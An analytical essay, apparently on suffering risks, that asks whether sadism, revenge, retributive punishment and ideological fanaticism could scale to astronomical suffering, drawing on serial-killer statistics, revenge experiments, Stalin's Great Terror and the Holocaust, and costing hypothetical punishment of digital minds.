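Serial killers offer a longer record of individual cruelty than any experiment, though not all of them kill because they enjoy the suffering. *Stochastic modeling of a serial killer* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2012) begins with Andrei Chikatilo, who murdered 53 people in the twelve years before his arrest in 1990. The gaps between his murders ranged from three days to 986.

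In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, a killer's urge depends on how many neurons in his brain are firing at once. Each firing neuron sets off others at random, so the number follows a random walk. When it has stayed above a threshold for a day, he kills. They assume that the murder has a "sedative effect", which brings the number back down to the threshold, where the random walk starts again. The time a random walk takes to return to its starting point follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so a gap of 400 days between murders should be an eighth as likely as a gap of 100 days.

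It follows that a killer who last struck n days ago has a 1/(2n) chance of killing today, which is 5% on the tenth day and 0.5% on the hundredth. The murder calms him, yet he is much more likely to kill on any given day in the following weeks than on a day a year later. Chikatilo's record roughly matches this.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Statistical study of time intervals between murders for serial killers*, repeated the analysis with 2,837 gaps from 1,012 American killers who acted alone. The gaps ranged from one day to over 46 years, and they found no typical cooling-off period. Among the 34 killers who had killed on at least ten dates, the median gap was between 33 and 64 days, the longest was over 15 years, and the exponent was 1.46. Lonnie Franklin, known as the "Grim Sleeper", has no known murders between 1989 and 2002. Many people suspected that he had undiscovered victims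 from those years, but Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that a 13-year gap should occasionally occur. If Franklin did stop killing for that long, his desire to kill returned after more than a decade.

Very short gaps between murders are rarer than the model predicts. Simkin and Roychowdhury attribute this to a lack of safe opportunities, but a few days of satisfaction after each murder would have the same effect.

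The data therefore show that the desire to kill recurs, but they are a poor test of whether it fades over a lifetime. Simkin and Roychowdhury pool the gaps between murders regardless of order, so a killer whose gaps lengthened from a week to a year would look the same as one whose gaps shortened from a year to a week. The sample also includes only people who killed on at least two dates, so it leaves out anyone who lost interest after a single murder.

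The number of murders per killer is no clearer as evidence. In the same sample, 42% killed on exactly two dates and only four people killed on more than 32, which could mean that most soon lost the desire to kill. But *Estimating the number of serial killers that were never caught* (2021) derives a similar pattern from a model without satiation, in which each murder carries some risk of a blunder. If the first blunder ends the series, killers with a 50% risk per murder will average two murders, and those with a 2% risk will average fifty. Mixing careless and careful killers gives many short series and a few long ones. In this model killers stop because of their blunders, which would not limit a ruler who controlled the police.

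### A recurring appetite over a very long life

Suppose a killer with Chikatilo's record of 53 victims in twelve years lived indefinitely, was never caught and never permanently lost the desire to kill. At that rate, he would kill 53 million people in 12 million years.

The random-walk model gives much smaller totals. The gaps between murders have no finite average because extremely long ones are too common, and he is likely to have longer gaps the longer he lives. The expected number of murders eventually grows with the square root of time, so a life a hundred times as long brings only ten times as many victims. Both calculations in the table start from Chikatilo's actual total.

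| Length of life | Victims at a constant rate | Victims if the total grows with the square root of time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 53 | 53 |
| 12,000 years | 53,000 | about 1,700 |
| 12 million years | 53 million | 53,000 |
| 12 billion years | 53 billion | about 1.7 million |

Researchers disagree about which column is closer to the truth. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argued that the gaps follow a lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail but has a finite average. The total would then eventually grow in proportion to time, as it would at a constant rate. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that human lives are too short to contain the longest gaps, and that this cut-off makes a power law look lognormal. We cannot tell from data on ordinary lifetimes how long the gaps would become in a life of millions of years.

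Neither column reaches a trillion, because one man taking victims one at a time is slow. In both cases each victim satisfies him for a while, but the harm is far greater if the victims are digital and he leaves them running when he loses interest. At the constant rate, the 53 million victims he collected over 12 million years would together have suffered for about 320 trillion years. At 20 watts each, they would need about one gigawatt. Under the square-root calculation, his 53,000 victims would have suffered for about 420 billion years in total, or roughly four years for every person who has ever lived.

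### Does a sadist have to watch?

If a sadist enjoys only the suffering he watches, the time he can spend watching limits the number of victims. Someone who watched for 16 hours a day and gave each victim one minute would see about 350,000 a year, or 17.5 million in fifty years. At an hour each, he would see about 290,000 in fifty years. Recordings would reduce the number of victims, since many sadists could watch the same recording. Lobbestael and colleagues count the enjoyment of pain that someone else inflicts as a form of sadism in its own right.

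However, sadists seem able to enjoy a victim's suffering without seeing the victim. In one of the Chester studies, the researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed the act more than others did if they thought the person had suffered, but less if they thought the noise had done no harm. Written descriptions of harm can also please sadists a little. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, everyday sadism correlated with positive feelings about descriptions of emotional harm (0.13) and of harm in general (0.22).

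A person can believe that any number of victims are suffering. A ruler could read in a few seconds that three billion minds were in torment. It is unknown whether he would enjoy that more than reading about three million. If his pleasure comes from the handful of victims he can imagine, the additional billions don't add to it, and he has no reason to use electricity on them.

People can enjoy hurting others even when the harm is not real, as long as they believe it is. Participants enjoyed grinding bugs although no bugs were killed, and students blasted an opponent who did not exist. A sadist who wanted only the pleasure could in principle get it from convincing fakes. Violent video games may already serve some of this purpose. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, violent play was more clearly associated with less negative mood among sadistic players than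 non-violent play was, though the two kinds of game hardly differed in their association with positive mood. Fakes may be poor substitutes when people know they are fake, though. In the experiment by Martens and Kosloff, killing did not escalate among participants who knew it was simulated. Chester proposes in the SPSP essay that showing sadists that their victims are not really suffering might deter them, but says the idea needs more testing.

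All of this assumes that the sadist wants an experience. Suppose someone could either have a million strangers suffer and forget at once that he had agreed to it, or watch a perfect imitation that he believed was real but in which nobody suffered. A person who wants the pleasure should choose the imitation, while a person who wants the suffering to exist should choose the million victims. None of these experiments offered such a choice, and questionnaire items such as "I enjoy hurting people" cannot distinguish the two motives. A person with the second motive does not need to watch, so his attention would not limit the number of victims he wanted, and boredom would give him no reason to stop.

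## Does the wish to punish grow with the number of people to punish?

Someone who punishes out of anger or a sense of justice doesn't have to enjoy or watch the punishment, so boredom and limited attention may not stop him. He might still stop because he feels that the wrongdoer has suffered enough, or because a thousand wrongdoers make him no angrier than one. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, though only with small harms and few offenders.

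### What satisfies revenge

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, had students play an investment game in groups of four, with a computer program secretly playing the other three members. The game added 40% to the players' investments and split the total equally, so the group did best if everyone invested, but each player did best by keeping the money. One of the program's characters, always a woman, urged everyone to cooperate and then invested nothing. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

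At the end, 15 students got the chance to fine other players, paying five cents for every fifteen cents the target lost. Fourteen of them fined the cheat. They spent 51 cents on average, about a fifth of what they had earned. Another 15 students finished the game without hearing about fines. The punishers felt worse than these students, averaging 3.52 against 4.79 on a seven-point mood scale. The largest gap was in how vengeful they felt, with the punishers scoring about two points higher. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also thinking about the cheat more (4.33 against 2.67). Yet all 15 students who had the chance to fine believed they would have felt worse without it.

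A later experiment in the same paper found the same result and added a group of students who only learned that another player had fined the cheat. They felt better than the students who had imposed a fine themselves (4.33 against 3.74), but no better than those who knew of no punishment (4.58).

Taking revenge did not seem to leave the students less vengeful, though it should have if revenge worked like hunger. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that punishing the cheat kept her on the students' minds, which kept their mood low, and that the low mood kept them thinking about her. Students who had no chance to punish her moved on. But each student could fine her only once, so the experiments don't show whether the punishers would have gone on paying to do it. The experiments also had about 15 people per group and followed them for ten minutes.

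According to idw, a German science news service, the psychologists Eder and Mitschke did find that people felt more positive after taking revenge, but even more positive when nobody had punished anyone.

Revenge may satisfy people only under certain conditions. In *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) tested whether victims are content once the offender suffers, even through bad luck, or once he understands why they took revenge. Their experiment varied whether revenge or fate made the offender suffer, and whether he showed that he understood the cause. They measured satisfaction indirectly, by how quickly participants recognised aggressive words when deciding whether strings of letters were words. People who have not yet reached an aggressive goal should recognise these words faster. By this measure, participants were more satisfied if they had taken revenge and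 the offender signalled that he understood it.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested how much punishment people would give up so that the offender would know the reason for it. In their main experiment, 805 online participants each learned that another person had left them with at least 40 of 50 tedious tasks for the same pay. They could leave that person's surprise $1 bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents, at no cost to themselves. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message. Without a message, 20% of participants chose it. When the message said only that the bonus had been reduced, 26% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the message also gave unfairness as the reason, 41% did. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have chosen the 90-cent cut.

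A motive of this kind has a natural end, because once an offender grasps why he is suffering, more suffering adds nothing to his understanding. But an avenger might never believe that the offender understood, and not everyone who punishes wants to be understood. In an earlier, hypothetical version of the study, 40% of 194 people took the whole dollar, the most they could take, and 23% of those sent no message. One of them said the offender did not deserve an explanation.

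Researchers disagree about what avengers want. Mitschke, in *Facing Enemies*, argues that the immediate goal of revenge is the opponent's suffering, because avengers' mood improved when they saw suffering that fitted the punishment. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, argues that revenge "wants deterrence" and that institutions could provide it in other ways. Molnar and colleagues found that a wish to deter could not explain why their participants cared what the offender believed. The disagreement matters for scale because an avenger who wants the offender to understand, or to be deterred, can be satisfied after modest harm to one person, while a wish for suffering has no such obvious end.

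### Outrage and large numbers

If someone punished an astronomical number of people, most of them would be strangers to the punisher, and anger at strangers may be weaker. In the game studied in *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005), players who had contributed to a group could pay to punish those who had kept their money. They punished identified wrongdoers more than unidentified ones, even when identifying them revealed nothing meaningful, and the players' anger accounted for the difference.

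Later results conflict on how identifying an offender affects punishment. In *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Blanke and Twardawski list several studies in which people treated identified offenders more leniently, in cases ranging from littering to alleged sexual harassment. They suspect that the results differ because victims grow angrier at an identified offender, whereas uninvolved observers begin to see the offender's reasons. In 2024, Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted their plan to test this directly. In an experiment from *Of facts and faces*, a name and a personal fact about the offender or the victim made no difference to what observers did. The better-known claim that people help identified victims more is also in doubt. Blanke and Twardawski cite several failed replications and a 2024 re-analysis that found strong evidence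 against an average effect.

If Blanke and Twardawski are right, personal grudges will probably weaken as enemies become anonymous, but officials who punish on behalf of others will probably become harsher. Officials would carry out most punishment on a huge scale.

Nordgren and McDonnell (2011) asked 60 participants about a financial adviser who had defrauded his clients. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, participants judged the fraud less serious when it had 30 victims than when it had three. Asked to imagine one of the victims, they listed about three fewer traits when there were 30, so their picture of the victim was probably vaguer. When the researchers made the victims easier to identify, participants gave the same punishment for both frauds.

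Nordgren and McDonnell also looked at more than 130 jury verdicts in cases involving asbestos, lead paint and toxic mould. Juries awarded lower punitive damages, the sums meant to punish a defendant, when there were more victims, as the ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide* reports. Lawsuits differ in many other ways, so the verdicts are weaker evidence than the experiments. Brent Strickland, commenting on the Cognition and Culture page, points out that the experiments compared two or three victims with 20 or 30. People grasp numbers up to about three at a glance and only estimate larger ones, so the effect may arise at that boundary and may not exist between 30 victims and 30 million.

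Scope neglect is the tendency of feelings and judgements to respond weakly to quantity. It probably arises because people judge a crime by how they feel about a typical instance of it, and imagining one cheated client produces much the same feeling however many others there were. A judge who set sentences this way would not give the killer of a thousand people a thousand times the sentence for one murder.

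People are also bad at turning feelings into amounts. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service about cases of harm from faulty products. Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different races largely agreed on which cases were more outrageous and deserved more punishment. The agreement broke down when they had to name a sum of money, because dollars have no upper limit and people did not know what sum would make a defendant suffer appropriately. People who saw only one case also tended to rate it near the middle of any scale with fixed ends, which leaves little room for a much worse case to stand out. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the study.

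If a punisher could choose any number of years of suffering, a moderate and widely shared level of outrage could produce a sentence of ten years or ten million, just as it could produce very different penalties in dollars.

*Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?* (Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi, 2020) surveyed 779 people in France about an adviser who had stolen from his employer and an entrepreneur who had evaded tax. Some read about one offender, others about two or 30 who had acted independently. The number of offenders did not affect the punishment people recommended for each one. With controls for age, education and similar factors, people judged the theft slightly more severe when there were one or two thieves than when there were 30. But nearly half of all respondents gave the highest severity rating in each case, so the scale could not have measured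 much more outrage.

That result implies that total punishment grows in full proportion to the number of offenders, though it may look like scope neglect. If each thief gets the same sentence, 30 thieves get 30 times as much punishment as one. The survey's format encouraged this, since it asked for a sentence per person and the respondents had no prisons to pay for. But laws also set sentences per person. If a ruler decrees ten years for every traitor, the total depends on how many traitors his police find, and he need not feel angrier about the millionth than about the first.

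### What a wrongdoer can deserve

Most retributivists hold that punishment must be proportionate to the gravity of the wrong. If someone sincerely applies this rule, his wish to punish can be fully satisfied, because he wants to punish each guilty person only up to a certain amount and innocent people not at all. If ten people are guilty, he would consider it unjust to punish an eleventh.

Under the oldest version of the rule, an eye for an eye, each wrongdoer deserves to suffer as much as he made others suffer. Deserved punishment can then add at most as much suffering as the crimes caused, so the total could not be astronomical unless the crimes had already caused nearly that much. The exception is a crime with many participants. If each of a hundred guards deserves to suffer as much as all the victims in their camp combined, the deserved punishment is a hundred times the victims' suffering.

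Other versions of proportionality are looser. Philosophers of punishment distinguish how crimes rank from how much punishment each deserves. In a study by Sunstein and colleagues, people agreed on the ranking but differed widely on the amounts. So most people would object if theft carried a longer sentence than murder, but making every sentence a thousand times longer would leave the ranking intact.

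The cap also applies to each person separately, so the total rises with the number of guilty people. If one in a thousand of Newberry's 140 trillion digital minds committed a serious crime, 140 billion minds would deserve punishment. That is more than the number of people who have ever lived. Whether this would be an s-risk depends on how harsh the sentences were.

Proportionality would limit the number of victims much less if punishers could lengthen sentences, count more people as guilty or copy the guilty.

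### Longer sentences

At present, no prison sentence can last longer than the prisoner's life. In 2015 a Colorado judge sentenced James Holmes, who had murdered 12 people in a cinema, to 12 life terms plus 3,318 years. Holmes will die long before he could serve the additional years, so adding them cost nothing.

In 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog how technology might change punishment. She began with Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy whose mother and her partner had starved and beaten him to death. A court had just sentenced each of them to at least 30 years, which seemed to Roache mild for the crime. She discussed, but did not recommend, extending prisoners' lives so that they could serve far longer, giving them drugs that make time seem to pass more slowly, and uploading them, which means copying their minds onto a computer.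 An upload that ran a million times faster than a brain would live through a thousand-year sentence in less than nine hours.

Even in that case, a strict rule of equal suffering would not justify a thousand-year sentence. Daniel was ill-treated for months and lost about 75 years of life, so an equal punishment would be less than a century for each killer. Longer lives would let a principled retributivist carry out sentences he already thinks are deserved, but would give him no reason to think anyone deserves more.

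The greater danger is how people would choose the number of years. A judge who now gives a life sentence because it is the harshest available would have to name a figure. If people set years the way they set dollar amounts, the figures would vary wildly, and a few enormous sentences could account for most of the total. Those sentences would also be cheap to carry out. A digital prisoner who needed 20 watts would use about 175,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a thousand years of experience, which would cost roughly $9,000 at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

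### More people counted as guilty

Proportionality limits how much punishment a guilty person deserves, but it does not determine who is guilty. The court in Koblenz convicted Raslan as an accomplice to torture that other people mostly carried out. Similar reasoning could extend to the clerk who kept the files, the driver who brought the prisoners, the citizen whose taxes paid for the building and the neighbour who heard screams and said nothing, though people disagree about where guilt should stop.

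Guilt can also extend to thoughts. Sunstein and colleagues note that retributivists care about a wrongdoer's state of mind as well as the harm, because some intentions express contempt for another person's worth. A punisher who gave that contempt enough weight could condemn people who had harmed nobody. Many regimes have widened the category of enemies in this way.

Geiser (2022) argues in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* that people are more willing to raise their condemnation for a worse act than to lower it for a lesser one, because they do not want to play down harm. People who judge the worse act first therefore recommend more similar punishments for the two. A regime that began with torturers and then moved on to neighbours who had stayed silent might punish the neighbours almost as harshly. Neighbours usually outnumber torturers, so most of the suffering would then fall on people who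 had done very little.

### Copies of the guilty

Suppose a murderer's mind runs on a computer and his captors copy it. The copy remembers the murder, has the same character and would do it again. Whether it is guilty depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. If the answer is a continuous body or physical process, the copy is a new person who has never done anything, and its memories are of someone else's crime. If the answer is continuity of memory and character, both minds have an equal claim to be the murderer. But they cannot both be the one man who committed the crime, because they are now two people living different lives.

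The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that in such cases identity matters less than how strongly someone's memories, intentions and character connect him to the earlier person. He also thought it defensible that a convict deserves less punishment as those connections weaken. A copy made today has connections as strong as the original's, so on this view it would seem to deserve as much punishment. A copy made from a scan taken years before the murder would deserve no punishment for it.

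Strong connections don't settle whether each copy deserves the whole punishment or only a share of it. A good argument for sharing it is that there was only one murder, and it would be strange if the captors could increase what a man deserves by copying him. But suppose the murderer copied himself before his arrest, so that one of him could go to prison while the other stayed free. Most people would probably say that the free copy had escaped justice, which suggests that each copy is fully guilty.

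The two intuitions are consistent if guilt depends on who made the copy, so that a wrongdoer cannot reduce his punishment by copying himself and a punisher cannot increase it by copying him. A principled retributivist who accepts this still has a satiation point. If he rejects it, he must also decide whether it is good to create guilty people in order to punish them. Most retributivists would say no, because they value punishment only as a response to a wrong that has already happened. Someone who thinks every punished wrongdoer makes the world better has a reason to keep making copies to punish.

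A person driven by hatred may not care about any of this. The copy looks and sounds like his enemy, and begs as his enemy would. Because it remembers the offence, it can understand why it is suffering, which would satisfy the kind of avenger Gollwitzer and Denzler describe. Each copy also remains an identified individual, however many there are. If victims do get angrier at offenders they can identify, anonymity should not weaken his anger at a million copies of one enemy, as it would with a million strangers.

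Other haters might see a copy as a fake and feel cheated, especially if the original had died unpunished. Researchers have not tested any of this, but they could adapt revenge experiments to see whether participants would still pay to punish an exact duplicate of the player who cheated them.

Even a hater who accepted the copies as real might get little from having more of them. If he wants the offender to understand why he is being punished, one copy that understands may be enough. However, he could also restart a copy from a saved state and watch it realise why it was there as if for the first time. The offender would never get used to the punishment, and it would continue until the hater tired of it.

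### A billion years for one enemy

Suppose a ruler makes a million copies of one hated person and runs each at a thousand times normal speed for a calendar year. Each copy lives through 1,000 years, for a total of a billion years.

If a mind running at normal speed uses 20 watts, and power use rises in proportion to speed, each copy needs 20 kilowatts and all the copies together need 20 gigawatts. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly $9 billion for the year, not including the computers. Many governments could afford that, and so could some individuals.

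For comparison, suppose the enemy's record matches that of Duch, the head of the S-21 prison, who oversaw at least 12,272 executions. If each victim lost 40 years of life, and each lost year counts as a year of torment, proportionality allows about 490,000 years of torment. Whether the ruler has gone too far depends on whether the copies are guilty.

| Are the copies guilty? | Total they deserve | What a billion years would be |
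|---|---|---|
| No, they are new people | 0 | entirely undeserved |
| Yes, but they share one man's guilt | 490,000 years | about 2,000 times too much |
| Yes, each of them in full | 490 billion years | about a five-hundredth of what they deserve |

If the copies shared one man's guilt, a principled ruler would have to switch them off after a little over four hours. If each copy bore the full guilt, he would have to keep all million running for about 490 years, and every further copy would add 490,000 years to the total. Even a sincere commitment to proportionality therefore limits the suffering only if the ruler's view of how guilt applies to copies also limits it.

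A ruler who simply hated the man would have no such number to aim for. Scope neglect suggests that punishing a million copies would not please him a million times as much as punishing one, and he might barely notice the difference. If he wanted the electricity for something else, that could be enough to spare most of the copies. If he had no other use for it, even a slight preference for more victims would be enough for him to punish them all.

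The billion years would amount to less than four days for every person who has ever lived, so the example falls short of an s-risk by the Earth-based standard. If the copies kept running for 120 years, the total would be at least a year for each of those people, even though the ruler hated only one man.

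## Have ideologies carried cruelty beyond personal enemies?

A ruler who hates one man would have to copy him a million times to get a million victims, but an ideology can reach that number by declaring a whole class of people to be the enemy. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet camps, made a similar point in *The Gulag Archipelago*, in a passage reprinted in the Lyceum Institute's *Solzhenitsyn on Ideology* (2023). He wrote that Shakespeare's villains know they are wicked and stop at about a dozen corpses. He thought that real evildoers must first believe they are doing good, and that ideology gives them this belief and the resolve to carry on. He blamed ideology for villainy "on a scale calculated in the millions", as quoted in VoegelinView's *Judging Communism and All Its Works*.

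Ideology could have this effect by suppressing the kind of conscience that tormented Macbeth, so that people who already had reasons to kill could kill more. It could also give them a new reason, the wish for certain people to suffer. The difference matters for scale because suppressing people's conscience does not make them want more victims than their other aims require.

### From an enemy to a category

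*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, makes the most detailed case for worrying about ideology. It argues that certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness for violence strengthen one another. It describes fanatics as people who treat a book, a leader or a party as infallible and believe they are fighting a total war against evil that justifies any means.

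The most dangerous fanatics are certain of their beliefs, hate a group, and accept violence. A "Bayesian Nazi", who held his beliefs only as probabilities, could still change his mind. Someone who was certain but hated nobody would have no motive for mass harm, and someone who hated a group but rejected violence would leave it alone.

Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and do not want them to suffer extremely or forever. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism can remove both limits. A fanatic may think that everyone who disagrees with him is guilty and deserves far worse than ordinary punishment.

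Such a category can include people not yet born and people the fanatic has never met. In *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities*, Tietjen (2023) defines fanaticism partly as devotion to a sacred value that "demands universal recognition". Under that definition, a dissenter on another planet would be as much of an enemy as one next door. The category can also grow to include people on the fanatic's own side. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, although they were fellow communists, and the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered Muslims whom it judged insufficiently pious.

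### Are moral aims harder to satisfy?

Optimists expect cruel people to run out of things they want, which Althaus and his co-authors think is more likely for selfish wants than for moral ones. They suggest that most people would be happy with a galaxy or two, and frugal people with a single solar system. Distant galaxies are worth almost nothing to an egoist but matter a great deal to someone whose moral aims cover the whole universe. Fanatics have moral aims of this kind, so they may be more scope-sensitive than ordinary tyrants. Their examples include Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" and the global caliphate that Osama bin Laden and ISIS wanted.

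In the four-agent model, a fanatic of this kind would resemble the agent that values every victim equally if his cause required suffering. The examples show an ambition to rule widely and for a long time, but not that the cause required suffering. Someone can want to rule a galaxy without wanting anyone in it to suffer. Althaus and his co-authors are also cautious, calling greater scope-sensitivity "arguably just as plausible" as the reverse and noting that Hitler and Mao were often impatient.

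A murderous aim can also be scope-sensitive without giving anyone a reason to create more victims. A movement that wants a world without class enemies gets closer to its goal with every death, and has finished when none are left. It might insist on purging every inhabited planet, but it would have no reason to act on an empty one. Its victims could number in the trillions only if trillions of enemies already existed. An ideology that wanted its enemies to exist so that they could suffer would have no such limit, but none of the large secular regimes seems to have had that aim.

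### Members who outbid one another

An ideology might keep finding new enemies after destroying the original ones. In a purity spiral, members of a group compete to prove their commitment, which raises the standard for everyone. An account quoted by Leiter Reports (2020), a philosophy blog, calls this "moral outbidding" and cites the Salem witch trials and neo-Nazi groups that divide "Aryans" into ever purer sub-groups. According to the account, purity is relative, so a member can always be purer than someone else.

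Competition to appear loyal can raise both the severity of punishment and the number of people punished. When members of a ruling party discuss what to do with traitors, whoever proposes a harsher penalty might look loyal, and whoever objects might look like a traitor. People who favour leniency then keep quiet, and the next proposal starts from the harshest one so far. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a movement in which anyone who suggested mere execution, when others wanted eternal torture, would seem weak. They cite the French Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution as historical examples of such escalation, but describe the scenarios of endless suffering as "admittedly far-fetched".

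Philosophers have suggested why fanatics might be prone to cruelty beyond personal enemies. Paul Katsafanas argues that a fanatic needs to treat some value as sacred to preserve his own identity, which would make even mild dissent feel threatening. Tietjen adds that a fanatic's hostility towards dissent can turn against his own group and himself.

Members of a purity spiral want to outdo one another, so no amount of suffering would satisfy them all, even if nobody wants any particular amount. Yet the historical spirals ended, partly because they endangered the people taking part. In July 1794 Robespierre's colleagues, many of whom feared that they would be next, sent him to the guillotine. The hangings at Salem lasted less than four months. A spiral would lack this check if all its victims were outsiders, and might lack it if nobody could remove its leader.

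Punishments do not always become more severe, either. In the early 1950s Mao set quotas for executions, according to Tufts University's *China*, but his campaigns against corrupt officials and businessmen relied mostly on public criticism, internal exile, dismissal and long jail sentences. If the victims were digital, however, a zealot trying to outdo the others could always propose another century of punishment.

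### Deaths since 1800

Althaus and his co-authors list the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 and judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight. The two exceptions are King Leopold II's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

They also classified the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths by the killers' motives and type of government. These episodes account for 253 million of the 266 million total deaths. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69%), and non-fanatical ones for 40 million (16%). The remaining 39 million fall into neither group, perhaps because the motives were mixed or unclear.

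The share depends somewhat on what is counted. Althaus and his co-authors left out deaths from famines they considered unintended, including about 30 million in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25–30 million in British India. The table shows the effect of adding these deaths, using 27.5 million for India.

| What is counted | Total deaths | Deaths attributed to fanatics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with over 500,000 deaths, as in the essay | 253 million | 174 million | 69% |
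| Episodes with over 100,000 deaths, if none of the smaller ones was fanatical | 266 million | 174 million | 65% |
| Essay's episodes plus both famines, if the Great Leap Forward was fanatical | about 311 million | 204 million | 66% |
| Essay's episodes plus both famines, if neither was fanatical | about 311 million | 174 million | 56% |

Fanatical actors account for more than half of the deaths in every row, so the result holds under all of these choices. Other choices also affect the figures. The tolls for three nineteenth-century episodes include deaths from disease and starvation, and the essay roughly estimates that violence directly caused only half the deaths in two of them, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt in China. The list counts the Second World War as three episodes. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the top ten and reduce its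 fanatical episodes from eight to seven.

The classification is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Althaus and his co-authors made the judgements themselves and point out that they are not historians. For the ten worst atrocities, they asked whether fanaticism was at least among the few most important causes. Other causes could pass the same test, and the team thinks that competition for power was present in essentially all atrocities. The 174 million is therefore best understood as the number of deaths in which fanaticism played a substantial part, and many of those people might have died without it.

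Fanaticism is also hard to separate from totalitarian government. Totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of the deaths, and about 138 million of those are also among the 174 million attributed to fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors argue that the fanaticism came first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power. That is a good reason to think that fanatics build totalitarian states, but it doesn't show how much of the killing such states would do for other reasons.

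### Quotas in the Great Terror

Stalin's Great Terror of 1937–38 shows how an administration can expand a category of enemies. On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a secret telegram that gave 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot" and set up panels to sentence them, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*. On 30 July Nikolai Ezhov, head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, issued Order No. 00447 against former kulaks (peasants whom the regime classed as rich), criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements".

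The order, which appears in English in Orton's *NKVD Order No. 00447* (2023), called for the "most active" of these people to be shot and the rest to be sent to camps for eight to ten years. Three-person panels called troikas decided each case. Gregory writes that the decree built a "conveyer", a word people used for the Terror at the time, for processing large numbers of victims.

*Operational Order* (Ezhov, 1937) set the number of people each region was to shoot and imprison before the region's troika had examined any cases. Azerbaijan was to shoot 1,500 people and imprison 3,750, and the Moscow region was to shoot 5,000 and imprison 30,000. The printed totals in this version of the order are 72,950 to shoot and 177,500 to imprison, slightly below the usual figures of 76,000 and 193,000.

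The operation was planned to last four months but took about sixteen. The troikas sentenced 767,000 people, of whom the NKVD shot 387,000, according to Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, which takes its figures from the historian Nicolas Werth. The NKVD shot about five times as many people as planned and imprisoned twice as many.

Much of the pressure for higher quotas came from regional party and police officials, who kept asking Moscow to raise them, as Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* describes. In September 1937 the party leadership allowed Armenia to execute more people, and on 31 January 1938 it accepted an NKVD request for higher quotas in 22 republics and regions, according to Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*. In the same decision, the leadership told troikas elsewhere to finish by 15 February, as Bukovsky Archive's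 *31 January 1938, Pb 57-48* (2017) records. The archive also includes an October 1937 letter to Ezhov in which an NKVD official in Kuibyshev complained of malfunctioning troikas, unburied bodies and poor safety measures during interrogations.

The officials' requests do not show what they felt about their victims. Asking for a higher quota showed vigilance, and an official who reported that his region had run out of enemies might have come under suspicion himself. Fear and ambition could therefore have driven officials to outdo one another as in a purity spiral, even if they did not believe in the cause.

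Within a few months the NKVD had also begun separate campaigns against Germans, Poles, Latvians, the wives of "traitors" and former employees of the Far Eastern Railroad. A person could now be an enemy because of their nationality, marriage or old job. Werth estimates a total of about 800,000 executions in sixteen months.

That was about half a percent of the Soviet population of about 162 million. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a quarter of all Cambodians. If an ideology tends to condemn a certain share of the people it rules, the number of victims will grow with the population, while the number of a ruler's personal enemies may not. Half a percent of Newberry's 140 trillion digital minds would be 700 billion, and a quarter would be 35 trillion. This is a long extrapolation, because no fanatical regime has ruled more than about a billion people. Killing 700 billion minds painlessly would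 also be a catastrophe, but not an s-risk.

The Terror also stopped when Stalin wanted it to. Officials had been asking for higher quotas, but their zeal depended on demand from above, and they obeyed when he halted the operation in November 1938.

### Killing without pleasure

The German murder of the Jews shows even more clearly that an institution can keep killing when many of its members dislike the work. In 1941 and 1942 German units shot huge numbers of Jews at close range. The historian Christopher Browning studied one such unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before its first massacre, at the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted immediately. The battalion shot about 1,500 Jews that day, and many of the men were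 shaken afterwards.

Browning concluded that some of the men came to enjoy killing and that a minority refused or found ways to avoid it. The largest group did what the unit expected but did not seek opportunities to kill. Conformity, deference to authority and reluctance to leave the killing to comrades seem to explain their behaviour better than sadism.

The killers' distress was a practical problem for the SS, the Nazi organisation that directed the murders. In August 1941 its leader, Heinrich Himmler, watched a mass shooting in Minsk, and an SS general who was present later testified that he had warned Himmler about its effect on the men. The SS later used gas vans and then gas chambers, partly to spare the killers and partly because gas let a small staff kill more people in greater secrecy.

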